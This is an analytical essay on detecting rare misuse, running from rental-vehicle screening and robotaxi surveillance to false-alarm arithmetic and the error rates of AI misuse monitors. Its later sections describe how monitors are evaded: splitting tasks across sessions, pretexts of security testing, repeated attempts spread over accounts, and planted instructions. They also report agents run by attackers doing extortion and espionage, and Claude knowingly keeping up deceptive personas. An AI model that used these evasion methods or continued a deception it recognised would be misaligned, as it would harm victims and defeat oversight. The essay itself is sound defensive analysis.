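Turo, an American company whose app lets people rent their own cars to strangers, screens renters with much more data than a rental clerk has. Owners and renters sometimes don't meet, because a renter can collect the key from a lockbox or unlock the car by phone. The New Orleans attacker rented his truck through Turo. So did Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier and the suspect in the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on the same day.

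According to Axios, a renter has to provide a valid driving licence, an email and home address, and a payment card. Turo may also check the person's credit report, insurance score and criminal record, and it calculates a Turo Risk Score from more than 50 internal and external data sources. Both men passed the screening, and a Turo spokesperson said that they had valid licences, clean background checks and honourable discharges from the military. The Army, however, said Livelsberger was still serving and was on leave.

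The spokesperson argued that nobody, including the large rental companies and the police, would have flagged either man. Turo had an obvious interest in saying this, but it is plausible. A person's credit, insurance and criminal records can help predict whether they will crash a car, steal it or fail to pay, because those problems are common enough for a company to learn from many past cases. Very few renters commit mass murder, so companies have almost no past cases to learn from, and another 50 sources of such records would probably not help.

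The two failures on one day are good evidence that a clean record reveals little about what a first-time attacker intends, and neither man needed a false identity to pass. They don't prove that the score is useless, because Turo may have turned away people who would have done harm, and no one could tell. They also don't provide a miss rate, because that would require knowing how many would-be attackers had applied, including any whom Turo refused.

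### Why searching airline passengers is easier

Airlines once had a similar problem with customers who looked ordinary. Jenkins and Butterworth count 303 hijackings worldwide between 1968 and 1972, 123 of them in the United States. For much of that time a passenger could buy a ticket and board with no scrutiny. In November 1972 three fugitives with handguns and grenades hijacked Southern Airways Flight 49, demanded $10 million and threatened to crash the aircraft into a nuclear facility at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. American airports began screening every passenger in January 1973, and hijackings fell steeply.

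Screening was only part of the reason hijackings fell. Hijacking had also become more dangerous for the hijackers. None died in 1968 or 1969, but about 18% did in 1972. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba, where many hijackers had sought refuge, also agreed to return hijackers or prosecute them.

Airport screeners have a great advantage over rental clerks because passengers don't need weapons to fly. Screeners can remove any weapons and let everyone board without working out who is a hijacker, and honest passengers lose only a little time. A rental clerk can't remove the potential weapon, because it is the lorry the customer wants to rent.

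Even on aircraft, screening passengers for weapons is only a partial safeguard, because the aircraft can be used as a weapon. The attackers of 11 September 2001 used small blades to take control of four airliners, and the aircraft caused nearly all the deaths. Governments responded partly by requiring stronger cockpit doors, which keep passengers away from the controls. A rented lorry cannot be protected this way, because the renter has to drive it.

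### When the vehicle drives itself

Customers of the driverless taxi company Waymo are only passengers, so as long as the controls stay locked, the company doesn't have to guess whether a customer wants to drive into a crowd. In March 2024 a man got into the driver's seat of an empty Waymo car in Los Angeles and tried to put it in drive but couldn't work the controls, according to the LAPD's *Suspect Arrested in Attempt Vehicle Theft of Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Vehicle* (2024). A Waymo employee told him through the car's communication system to get out, and called the police when he stayed.

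*Autonomous Vehicles* (Black, 2018), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, describes two early warnings about driverless cars. In a 2014 assessment, the FBI called the technology "game-changing" for law enforcement and noted that a suspect fleeing in a driverless car would have both hands free to shoot at the police. The Finnish security firm F-Secure claimed to have "concrete evidence" that Islamic State was considering using self-driving cars for ramming attacks or in place of suicide bombers.

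Using driverless cars to deliver bombs is the more worrying possibility because the attacker could stay away from the scene and face much less danger. Jenkins and Butterworth suggest that the greater risk to drivers may explain why vehicle attacks have not multiplied as hijackings did. In their full records, which go back to 1964, 96 of 350 attackers (about 27%) died. A taxi company could at least stop one of its own driverless cars and look up who ordered it, but it could not do this with a private car whose owner had altered the software.

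In San Francisco's first known case of a robotaxi being used as a getaway car, a burglar rode a Waymo to a yoga studio in the Marina district one night in January 2026 and had it wait outside. In under three minutes he came out with an armful of sportswear, put it in the boot and rode away, according to Cassidy's *San Francisco Chronicle* report, *Waymo getaway a likely S.F. first*. *Police have yet to catch a thief who used a Waymo* (Bonk, 2026) points out that other thieves had used robotaxis before. In Los Angeles in 2025, someone allegedly robbed a grocery store and got into a Waymo, but the car pulled over when the police behind it switched on their emergency lights.

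The burglar used the car exactly as an honest customer would to pick something up from a shop, so his route and waiting time gave no sign of the crime. He also didn't need a human accomplice to drive him.

The detective on the case, Sergeant Tim Faye, told Cassidy, "I would think it would be easier to solve in a Waymo". Customers need an account with a payment card, and the company's latest Jaguars carry 29 cameras. But the account details didn't lead police to the burglar, and Faye noted that criminals often order services with stolen information or a disposable phone. By the time police filed a search warrant in April, Waymo no longer had the video from inside the car, and it had blurred the faces in the video of the street. Nearly six months after the burglary, police had not arrested anyone.

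### Watching the passengers

Waymo sometimes intervenes during a ride. Shortly before 4 a.m. on a day in early September 2026, it stopped a car in San Francisco's Richmond District and alerted emergency services. The company said it had detected a breach of its terms of service "involving a firearm", according to *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* (Landymore, 2026). Police found an AR-style "ghost gun", an untraceable home-made weapon. *Waymo Alerts San Francisco Police to Armed Juveniles Riding in Driverless Vehicle* (2026) reports that it was loaded. Police arrested a boy and a girl, who face charges of illegally possessing a firearm (Ruskin, 2026, *Pair of Juveniles Arrested After Waymo Reports 'AR-Style' Ghost Gun to SFPD*).

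It is unclear what the two intended to do with the rifle, but Waymo didn't need to know. Its passengers don't need guns any more than airline passengers do, so it can ban guns without refusing anyone a ride. Seeing a rifle is also much easier than working out what a passenger intends to do.

People who monitor a car's cameras can still misread what they see. In July 2026 Waymo told police in San Mateo, south of San Francisco, that two passengers seemed drunk and appeared to be firing a gun out of the window. The passengers were 15-year-olds with a toy that shot water beads. KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026) reports that the Waymo operator told the teens the car was having problems and was disabled. About half a dozen officers then surrounded the car and ordered them out. Police later released them to their parents.

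Waymo can also miss a real gun. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Waymo Passenger Finds Loaded Handgun Riding Shotgun In Autonomous Taxi* that a passenger in San Francisco found a loaded handgun on the back seat on 17 November 2026. An earlier rider had apparently left it there, and the car then picked up the next customer. Waymo later used its trip records to identify the earlier rider. These cases are far too few to estimate how often Waymo notices a weapon, and a gun that stays in a passenger's bag seldom makes the news.

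The San Mateo police announced their stop on Facebook with "Parents do you know where your teens are? @waymo does!" ABC News' *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* reports that some commenters objected to the surveillance, or to Waymo delivering the teenagers to the police. According to Waymo's support page, staff may view live video in more urgent circumstances. The company did not answer questions about how it had learned what the teenagers were doing.

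*Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Michigan Public, 2026), an NPR report, quotes experts who disagreed about Waymo's monitoring of passengers. The security expert Bruce Schneier compared the cameras to a taxi driver watching passengers in the mirror, and thought Waymo had good reason to protect its cars. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, said people think a car is private when no other person is in it with them. Alessandro Acquisti of MIT accepted that carriers may have a legal duty to report some things, but objected to companies using such duties as a pretext to collect identifiable data about everyone for unspecified future purposes. He also doubted that passengers know how companies will use the recordings.

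Schneier's comparison is convincing for live monitoring but much less so for stored video. A taxi driver soon forgets most passengers, and police can't search a driver's memory with a warrant. Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user data in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some data in response to more than 80% of them. Those figures cover all its services, including Waymo, so they don't show how often police obtain video from the cars.

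A company could limit what it stores and still watch for weapons. Waymo reported the rifle while the two passengers were still in the car, so it didn't need an archive of past rides. Older video would have helped in the yoga studio burglary, but deleting every other passenger's recordings seems worth losing a suspect in a sportswear theft. The same policy would be much harder to defend after a murder, and the company has to decide how long to keep video before it knows which crime police will investigate.

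## The arithmetic of looking for rare misuse

A real-time check on British van hires would have to find perhaps one attacker among millions of customers, and a company that monitors AI agents may face similar odds. When misuse is that rare, even a check that rarely makes mistakes will be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Whether screening is worthwhile also depends on what a flag leads to and how much harm it can prevent, which critics of mass screening often leave out.

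### Counting the alarms

Suppose a check with hit rate *t* and false positive rate *f* covers *N* cases, and the base rate of misuse is *b*. Then *Nb* cases are misuse and *N*(1 − *b*) are innocent, so the check raises *Nbt* true alarms and *N*(1 − *b*)*f* false ones. The probability *p* that an alarm is true is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and *N* cancels out:

$$p=\frac{b\,t}{b\,t+(1-b)\,f}$$

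This is Bayes' rule. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives a version that is easier to use:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

When a check with a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags a case, the odds of misuse increase by a factor of 900. If the odds started at one in 16 million, they are still only about one in 18,000 after the flag.

British firms make about 16.2 million car and van rentals a year, according to the BVRLA. If one renter a year were planning an attack and the check had the error rates above, it would flag about 16,200 innocent customers a year, or 44 a day, and catch 0.9 attackers on average. Only about one alarm in 18,000 would be true. An alarm would have an even chance of being true only if the check made about one false alarm per 18 million rentals, and no known check on people's intentions comes close to that.

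One attacker a year is probably an overestimate. Jenkins and Butterworth count 14 British attacks since 2013 with vehicles of any kind. The three London attacks with rental vehicles in 2017 average about one every four years over that period. At that rate, only one alarm in about 72,000 would be true.

*Extreme Rare Events Identification Through Jaynes Inferential Approach* points out that rarity alone doesn't make something hard to find. It also has to resemble what surrounds it. Orders for smallpox DNA are presumably rarer than attacks with rented vans, but a supplier's computer can spot one easily because almost no innocent order contains the same sequence. A van rental company, by contrast, can't get *f* anywhere near zero.

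### The dispute over data mining for terrorists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies considered searching large collections of personal records for patterns that might predict terrorism. Jonas and Harper (2006) argued against this in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, partly because of the arithmetic above. They cite a calculation that searching nearly 300 million people with 99% accuracy would flag about 3 million. They add that terrorism, like attacks by renters, offers too few past cases to learn from. Searching for unusual behaviour wouldn't help either, because terrorists could act as normally as possible.

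Jonas and Harper's main example is a list that Hank Asher, a data company owner, made shortly after the September 11 attacks. He searched for people with characteristics he considered suspicious, including their ethnicity and religion, and narrowed the results to 1,200 names. Five were hijackers. Jonas and Harper treat this as a failure, because over 99% of the names were wrong even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how.

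It is fair to object that the list was made with hindsight. That 99% of the people on it weren't hijackers is not a good objection, because one name in 240 was a hijacker's, compared with about one in 16 million in the population. If anyone could have produced such a list in August 2001, investigating all 1,200 people would have been well worth the trouble, although using ethnicity and religion to compile it would have raised other objections.

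Taipale (2007) replied to them in testimony to a Senate committee, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*. In his version of the calculation, a 99.9% accurate test finds 2,997 of 3,000 terrorists but wrongly flags 299,997 other people. He accepted the arithmetic but denied that real systems work this way. He argued that they use several stages, each of which only decides whom to examine next, so an alarm is a reason to investigate further and not a finding of guilt. He also suggested looking for more common preparatory acts, such as identity theft and money transfers, which provide more examples to learn from.

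The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start with known suspects and follow their connections, and Taipale wanted computers to do the same. Two of the hijackers were on a watchlist by late August 2001, and others had shared addresses, phone numbers or a payment card with them or with each other. Following such links narrows the search to a small set of people with a much higher base rate. But this works only against groups, because someone who plans a vehicle attack alone, or misuses an agent from a new account, may have no links to follow.

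The US National Research Council agreed with the critics. Tunkelang, in *NRC Report*, relays its conclusion that automated identification of terrorists is "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Munk (2017) states the objection in the title of *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*. False leads also take up investigators' time. Vice recalls an FBI official joking in 2006 that tips from the National Security Agency's wiretaps meant more "calls to Pizza Hut".

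### When an alarm is worth acting on

Banks live with false alarms about card fraud because each one costs only a phone call, as Schneier on Security's *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* notes. The cost of a wrong intervention therefore belongs in the calculation. Acting on an alarm pays when

$$p\,e\,H>(1-p)\,C$$

where *H* is the harm the misuse would cause, *e* is the share of that harm the intervention averts, and *C* is the cost of intervening against an innocent person.

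For the rental check, assume that an attack does £20 million of harm, that intervening averts half of it, and that a wrong intervention costs £20, roughly the price of a short delay and a phone call. If one alarm in 18,000 is true, acting on an alarm averts about £555 of harm on average and costs £20. The break-even point is one true alarm in 500,000.

But checking the other 16 million rentals also costs money. The table shows the yearly result for the whole scheme, including £324,000 for false alarms.

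| Cost of checking each rental | Share of harm averted | Harm averted | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0.10 | 0.5 | £9.0m | £1.9m | Gains £7.1m |
| £1 | 0.5 | £9.0m | £16.5m | Loses £7.5m |
| £0.10 | 0.05 | £0.9m | £1.9m | Loses £1.0m |
| £1 | 0.05 | £0.9m | £16.5m | Loses £15.6m |

If the check averts half the harm, the scheme breaks even at about 54p a rental. The assumed number of attackers matters just as much. With one attacker every four years, the £7.1 million gain in the first row shrinks to about £0.3 million. A single attack as deadly as the one in Nice, however, would justify a far more expensive scheme.

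The rule also lets a large enough benefit outweigh an innocent person's loss. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, a study of forensic evidence, finds that the best threshold for declaring a match depends on how many suspects are guilty. It also reports the legal scholar E.K. Cheng's view that courts must keep the risk of a false conviction low rather than only maximise the total benefit. The same concern might apply to permanently refusing someone a service, though not to a phone call.

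### Attackers who use something else

The lower value of *e* in the table accounts for substitution. If a refused renter attacks with another vehicle, the check has averted little harm even though it correctly refused the rental.

The evidence on rental attacks is consistent with either value. If the vehicle explained all of the nearly eightfold difference in deaths between rental attacks and others, forcing attackers to use something else would avert about seven-eighths of the deaths. If the attackers' planning explained it, the share might be close to zero. The London Bridge attackers' switch from a lorry to a van suggests a share in between.

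At *e* = 0.05, responding to an alarm is still worthwhile, because it costs £20 and averts about £55 of harm. But the scheme as a whole loses money, even at 10p a rental. So a rental company that already has such a check should respond to its alarms, but a government without one shouldn't build it.

For an AI agent, *e* depends on marginal risk. It is close to zero for a network inventory, but much higher for a whole break-in that the person couldn't manage alone or with another agent.

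### Error rates of working AI monitors

AI companies have begun to publish some of the numbers needed for this arithmetic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Anthropic's classifiers, programs that sort exchanges with its Claude models into harmful and harmless by looking for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the researchers ran the system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Because nearly all queries are innocent, the false positive rate is at most very slightly above 0.05%, and it is lower if some of the flags were correct.

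Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the first version. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that figure from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it rests on about 19 extra refusals. The team's own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and the improvement looks much smaller compared with that rate.

The calculation is per million exchanges because the traffic volume is not reported. The system flags 500 exchanges per million. Nobody knows how common misuse is or what share of it the system catches, so the table assumes the system catches 90% and tries three base rates.

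| Harmful exchanges per million (assumed) | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 499 | 1 in 556 |
| 10 | 9 | 491 | 1 in 56 |
| 100 | 90 | 410 | About 1 in 6 |

The flag rate also limits how common such misuse can be. If the system really catches 90% of it, there can't be more than about 556 harmful exchanges per million, because the system would otherwise have flagged more than 500.

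Each exchange in an agent's session is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a session has 100 exchanges and the monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of innocent ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags an innocent session at least once is 1 − 0.9995<sup>100</sup>, or about 4.9%. If it instead makes the same mistake throughout a few sessions and none in the rest, the chance stays at 0.05%. If ten sessions in a million are harmful and the monitor catches nine, the chance that a flagged session is harmful is between about 1 in 5,400, when errors are independent, and 1 in 57, when they are confined to a few sessions.

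Whether a company should refuse a flagged request depends on where in that range the true figure falls. In the earlier invented figures for network inventories, each intruder does $100,000 of damage and each administrator gets $50 of value. If refusing an intruder averts half the damage, refusal does more good than harm when at least one alarm in about 1,000 is true, which holds at one end of the range but not at the other. If losing an account costs an innocent firm $2,000, even a ban that averts all the damage is justified only when at least one alarm in 51 is true. So neither end of the range justifies a ban on one alarm, though asking who owns the network would be a small burden in either case.

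A monitor for network scans would probably do worse than a monitor for weapons, because administrators send the same requests as intruders. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, measures false positives separately on "hard negatives", innocent requests that resemble harmful ones. A single rate for all traffic can hide a high rate on hard negatives, since most traffic looks nothing like an attack.

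Lowering the threshold for refusal catches more misuse but makes each refusal weaker evidence of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and 4.7% of benign ones, compared with 66.2% and 1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratio *t*/*f* therefore fell from about 66 to about 18. The change can still be worthwhile when the risk is a biological attack. If refusing an innocent request costs $10 and stopping an attack saves $500 million, the change saves money overall as long as at least one request in about 225 million comes from a would-be attacker.

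Figures on banned accounts measure the share of interventions that were wrong. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. By the company's own judgement, at least 0.4% of the bans were mistakes. Among appealed bans, the share was 11%. Wrongly banned users probably appeal more often than others, so the share for all bans is likely between these two figures.

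These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so the total is a poor measure of dangerous misuse. It also changes quickly. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that the company overturned about 4% of the bans that users appealed in the second half of 2024. The rise to 11% could be due to more mistaken bans, more lenient reviewers or a different mix of cases.

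### Two checks in a row

Taipale's multi-stage system is now standard in AI monitoring. A first check that uses little compute covers everything, and a more careful second check covers only what the first flags. In the system Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage sent 55,000 of every million exchanges to the second, and the two stages together flagged 500. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to find messages about biology or cybersecurity, then a slower model that reasons about whether the response is dangerous.

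In the rental example, suppose police officers review every alarm, clear 99% of the 16,200 false ones and recognise 90% of the attackers flagged. That leaves 162 false alarms and 0.81 true ones a year, so about one in 200 is true. The second check makes an alarm 90 times more likely to be true and misses only a few more attackers.

The officers' review works this well only if their mistakes are independent of the computer's, and they usually aren't. If the computer flags a customer with a new licence who hires a large lorry at the last minute, an officer who reads the same record will find it odd for the same reasons. If the officers clear only 70% of the innocent customers, 4,860 false alarms remain and only about one alarm in 6,000 is true.

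Anthropic's measurements suggest that the errors of successive classifiers are very strongly correlated. One classifier that read every exchange refused 0.038% of live traffic. The researchers then tried a two-stage system whose first stage sent only about 10% of traffic to the second. If the stages had erred independently, refusals should have fallen to about 0.004%, but the system refused 0.036%. The comparison is rough because the classifiers came from different versions of Claude and some of the refusals were presumably correct. The researchers had also deliberately set the first stage to send on almost anything suspicious, since they mainly wanted to reduce computation, which fell by a factor of 5.4.

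A second check helps more if it uses different information from the first. The first stage of Anthropic's final system is a probe, a simple formula that scores the model's internal activity as the model writes. The second stage combines that score with one from a classifier that reads the text. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards, the probe's scores agreed less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe and classifier together also let fewer attacks through than either did alone. OpenAI likewise trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards.

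For van rentals, the equivalent of a probe would be getting information from outside the customer's file, such as by calling their employer. Having a second officer review the same file would add much less.

### Attackers who adapt

Evaluators usually measure a monitor's hit rate on stored examples, but a determined attacker keeps changing the request until something works. If a monitor catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

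Anthropic tested its final system against this by paying people to attack it. They spent about 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to find. That is encouraging, but paid testers also failed to find one method that worked on all the target questions against the earlier two-stage system. Experts outside the programme then found such methods, with considerable effort and automated tools. Once someone publishes a working method, the monitor catches a smaller share of the people who use it, but still flags innocent people as often as before.

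But attempts to evade a monitor can themselves be detected. Taipale describes British forces who ran roadblocks against the IRA and also watched the side roads for drivers who turned off to avoid them. Similarly, 100 attempts to get past a monitor produce about 99 alarms, and a company that connects those alarms to one person can act long before the attempt that succeeds. The attacker's obvious response is to spread the attempts over many accounts.

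### Whom to check first

Human reviewers can examine only some of the alarms, and it seems obvious that they should concentrate on the people with the highest risk scores. Schneier on Security's *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (2010) quotes a study by William Press that disputes this. Press assumed that one terrorist passes through airports repeatedly and that screeners keep no record of whom they have already cleared. If person *i* has a probability *r<sub>i</sub>* of being the terrorist and screeners check them with probability *q<sub>i</sub>* on each trip, the average number of trips until they check the terrorist is

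$$\sum_i \frac{r_i}{q_i}$$

With *N* travellers and *M* checks per trip, checking people in proportion to their risk takes an average of *N*/*M* trips to catch the wrongdoer, the same as checking at random, because screeners keep rechecking the same innocent high-risk people. The best rule in this setting is to check people in proportion to the square root of their risk.

Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, replied that Press had chosen the wrong goal, because an airport has to stop an attacker on the day of the attack and gets no second chance. In Meng's example, 880 travellers have different risks and screeners can check 220. Random checks miss the attacker 75% of the time, the square-root rule 34% of the time, and checking the 220 riskiest travellers 15% of the time. Meng also showed that the best rule moves towards random checking as the number of opportunities grows.

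Meng is right about airports, and his argument also applies to any single request that could do irreversible harm. An account that sends thousands of requests before it does much damage is closer to Press's traveller, except that an AI company can remember whom it has cleared. Both men assume that the risk scores are accurate. Turo's scores for its two renters were inaccurate, and an attacker who learns what earns a low score can stay out of the 220. A company should therefore choose some of its reviews at random, even if most go to the highest scores.

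## Recognising misuse in what an agent does

AI companies can monitor the agents they run, and the operations they have already caught show what misuse looks like. Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts, so most of the evidence concerns its Claude models.

### Two hacking campaigns in 2025

In the first case, one criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) lists at least 17 organisations as potentially affected in a single month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems, collected passwords inside the networks it entered, and sorted the stolen files. It also studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands started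 at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

The criminal had given the agent a standing file of instructions that presented the work as security testing under official contracts. Much of what the agent did was consistent with this, because testers also scan networks and collect passwords. That changed when the agent began to price the stolen data, because testers don't extort their clients. Anthropic banned the accounts and then started building a classifier for this kind of activity, so its standard checks were probably not designed to catch it.

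Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a larger operation than the extortion, which it says was discovered in June 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The agent also reported passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

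The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They relied mostly on standard testing tools, and their software gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The campaign was well under way by mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed it because the activity was so sustained. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

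At its peak the campaign carried out several operations a second, faster than any person can work. That speed shows that an agent is doing the work, but an honest testing firm's agent would be just as fast. The combination of targets may be a better sign of misuse, since few testers have contracts with government agencies in several countries at once.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable ones, so they aren't typical of misuse. Anthropic seldom states when it noticed an operation, but the activity it found shows roughly how far each had gone.

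| Operation | Target | What the agents did | What looked ordinary | How far it had gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Ran phishing campaigns, sorted stolen data, rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Registering web addresses, setting up servers | Theft of mail from at least eight organisations |
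| French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, including European political parties and media | Looked for weaknesses, reviewed code, wrote attack tools | Traffic mixed with that of customers whose access keys the activist had stolen | Access to at least 14 of the organisations |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Not stated | Wrote and tested rocket guidance software | Adapting an open-source autopilot | A test launch, which apparently failed |
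| Moscow procurement manager | European suppliers and export controls | Found middlemen, drafted tender documents and requests for quotes | Each request for a quote | One order that the manager described as shipped |
| Dating-app company in China | At least 25,000 users | Played more than 4,700 invented people | Each chat | About 2.4 million messages in two weeks |

The procurement manager was in the same business as the traders who buy washing-machine chips for Russia, and Anthropic calls each of the manager's requests "individually mundane". But the manager also had Claude write briefings for a director, which a chip distributor would never see, and these openly described the purchases as a way round European trade controls. People who use one agent for all their office work may also record their intentions in it, though a more careful buyer would keep such documents separate from the purchasing.

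Anthropic caught some influence operations much earlier. A French advertising agency used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles by the time Anthropic stopped the agency, but hardly anyone was reading them. Such a campaign needs a lot of writing before it can persuade anybody, which gives Anthropic time to notice. Anthropic has much less time to catch a break-in. One that it describes went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

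NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, a comment from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomes this record as evidence of what people have tried. NTI is most encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the examples. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company can only describe the operations it detected. The cases don't show what share of misuse Anthropic misses.

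*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 and listed the attack techniques the account had used. The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk. A Chinese espionage group scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. The group stood out because its agent chained the techniques together and chose the next step itself, which suggests that this behaviour is a sign worth watching for.

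Moving from machine to machine inside a network was the best single sign. The 54 accounts that used AI for this scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The comparison has two weaknesses as a guide to screening. The score counts how much the model contributed to the harm, so accounts that used it for hands-on intrusion were likely to score higher. And Anthropic had judged every account in the sample malicious, so the figures can't show how many honest security testers do the same thing.

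Guru and colleagues also found that the share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

### Why one request reveals so little

Most of the requests in each of these operations were ones that honest users also make. Some looked suspicious only when combined with other requests, and some only in light of a fact that the company didn't have.

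Splitting a task into steps that each look harmless can hide a harmful goal. Research papers call this decomposition. Anthropic saw this happen with an Iranian developer of surveillance malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work across smaller sessions.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful goals, presenting the same steps in one prompt, in one conversation, or in separate sessions with no shared history. Over 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7% for a single prompt, 26% for a conversation and 37.4% for separate sessions. Success meant obtaining at least half the items on a checklist, so it didn't always mean a usable result. Splitting up the steps made no meaningful difference to two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

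The dating apps show the other problem, which is that a monitor may lack a fact it needs. The company's instructions for Claude to play a character read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. The company committed the fraud by advertising the service as fully human and charging people to keep chatting. Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any exchange, so a monitor could have read all 2.4 million messages without learning what the advertisements promised. There were hints, since the instructions barred the personas from ever disclosing that they were automated, and in a few sampled chats Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning before continuing in character. But a role-play app whose customers know they are talking to a machine might give similar instructions.

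Reading more of the conversation therefore helps detect split tasks, but not every kind of disguise. The useful check on the dating apps would have been to download one and read its description.

### Too early, in time or too late

A monitor that reads a whole task still has to raise the alarm at a useful moment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests this with about 6,200 agent transcripts. In 1,165 of them, a user makes a series of requests, which add up to something harmful in half the cases. Another 582 are harder versions of the harmful ones. In 2,828, someone planted a malicious instruction in an email or other material that the agent reads, and in the remaining 1,644 the agent refuses a harmful request. The Oxford researchers evaluated 17 monitor configurations, most of them language models with different prompts and different views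 of the conversation.

One transcript records a phishing attack in 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. At message 1 the agent is only looking up a company's staff website, so an alarm there would be too early. At message 25 the agent commits to sending employees a deceptive email. At message 67 it commits to passing the stolen data to the attacker, and it does so at message 68, so an alarm at message 71 would be too late.

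Pramod and colleagues call the stretch from message 25 to message 68 the harm window. A monitor receives credit only if its first alarm comes at a message *t* that satisfies

$$E\le t\le X$$

where *E* is the agent's first commitment to anything harmful and *X* is the point at which it carries out the overall goal. Most earlier benchmarks gave credit for an alarm anywhere in a harmful transcript, which would include message 1 and message 71.

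Both ends of the window are debatable. The agent writes the deceptive email at message 14, and a company would surely prefer to stop it then rather than wait until message 25. By message 67, the agent has collected employees' passwords and logged in with them, so an alarm can count as timely even after considerable damage. To protect those employees, a company would need to close the window sooner.

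### Judging content or judging actions

A monitor can look for harmful-looking text in a conversation or for harm in the agent's latest action. The difference matters most when someone has planted an instruction, such as an order on a web page to forward a user's private files. One agent may ignore the order and finish its job, while another obeys it. A monitor that judges content will find both transcripts suspicious because they contain the same malicious text, but one that judges actions can tell which agent obeyed.

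The table gives results for four monitors, all running on Google's Gemma 4 language model. The overall score is the probability that a monitor rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the other columns, the researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| Monitor | Overall score, split tasks | Harmful split tasks caught | Caught in time | Overall score, planted instructions | Caught in time |
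|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the latest action, sees only that message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| Judges content, sees the whole conversation so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | Could not meet the 10% limit |
| Judges the latest action, sees the whole conversation so far | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Picks out suspicious passages, then scores them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

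The monitor was useless against planted instructions when it checked content, but very good when it checked actions instead. On split tasks, the switch barely lowered the overall score. A company that can run only one monitor should therefore use it to check the agent's actions.

The monitors' alarms on split tasks are timed much worse than the overall scores suggest. Even the best monitor in the table raised its first alarm inside the window in only half the harmful transcripts, and nearly all the mistimed alarms came early. The researchers examined 21 early alarms and found that the monitors had often reacted to preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. In one of the 21, nothing harmful had happened yet.

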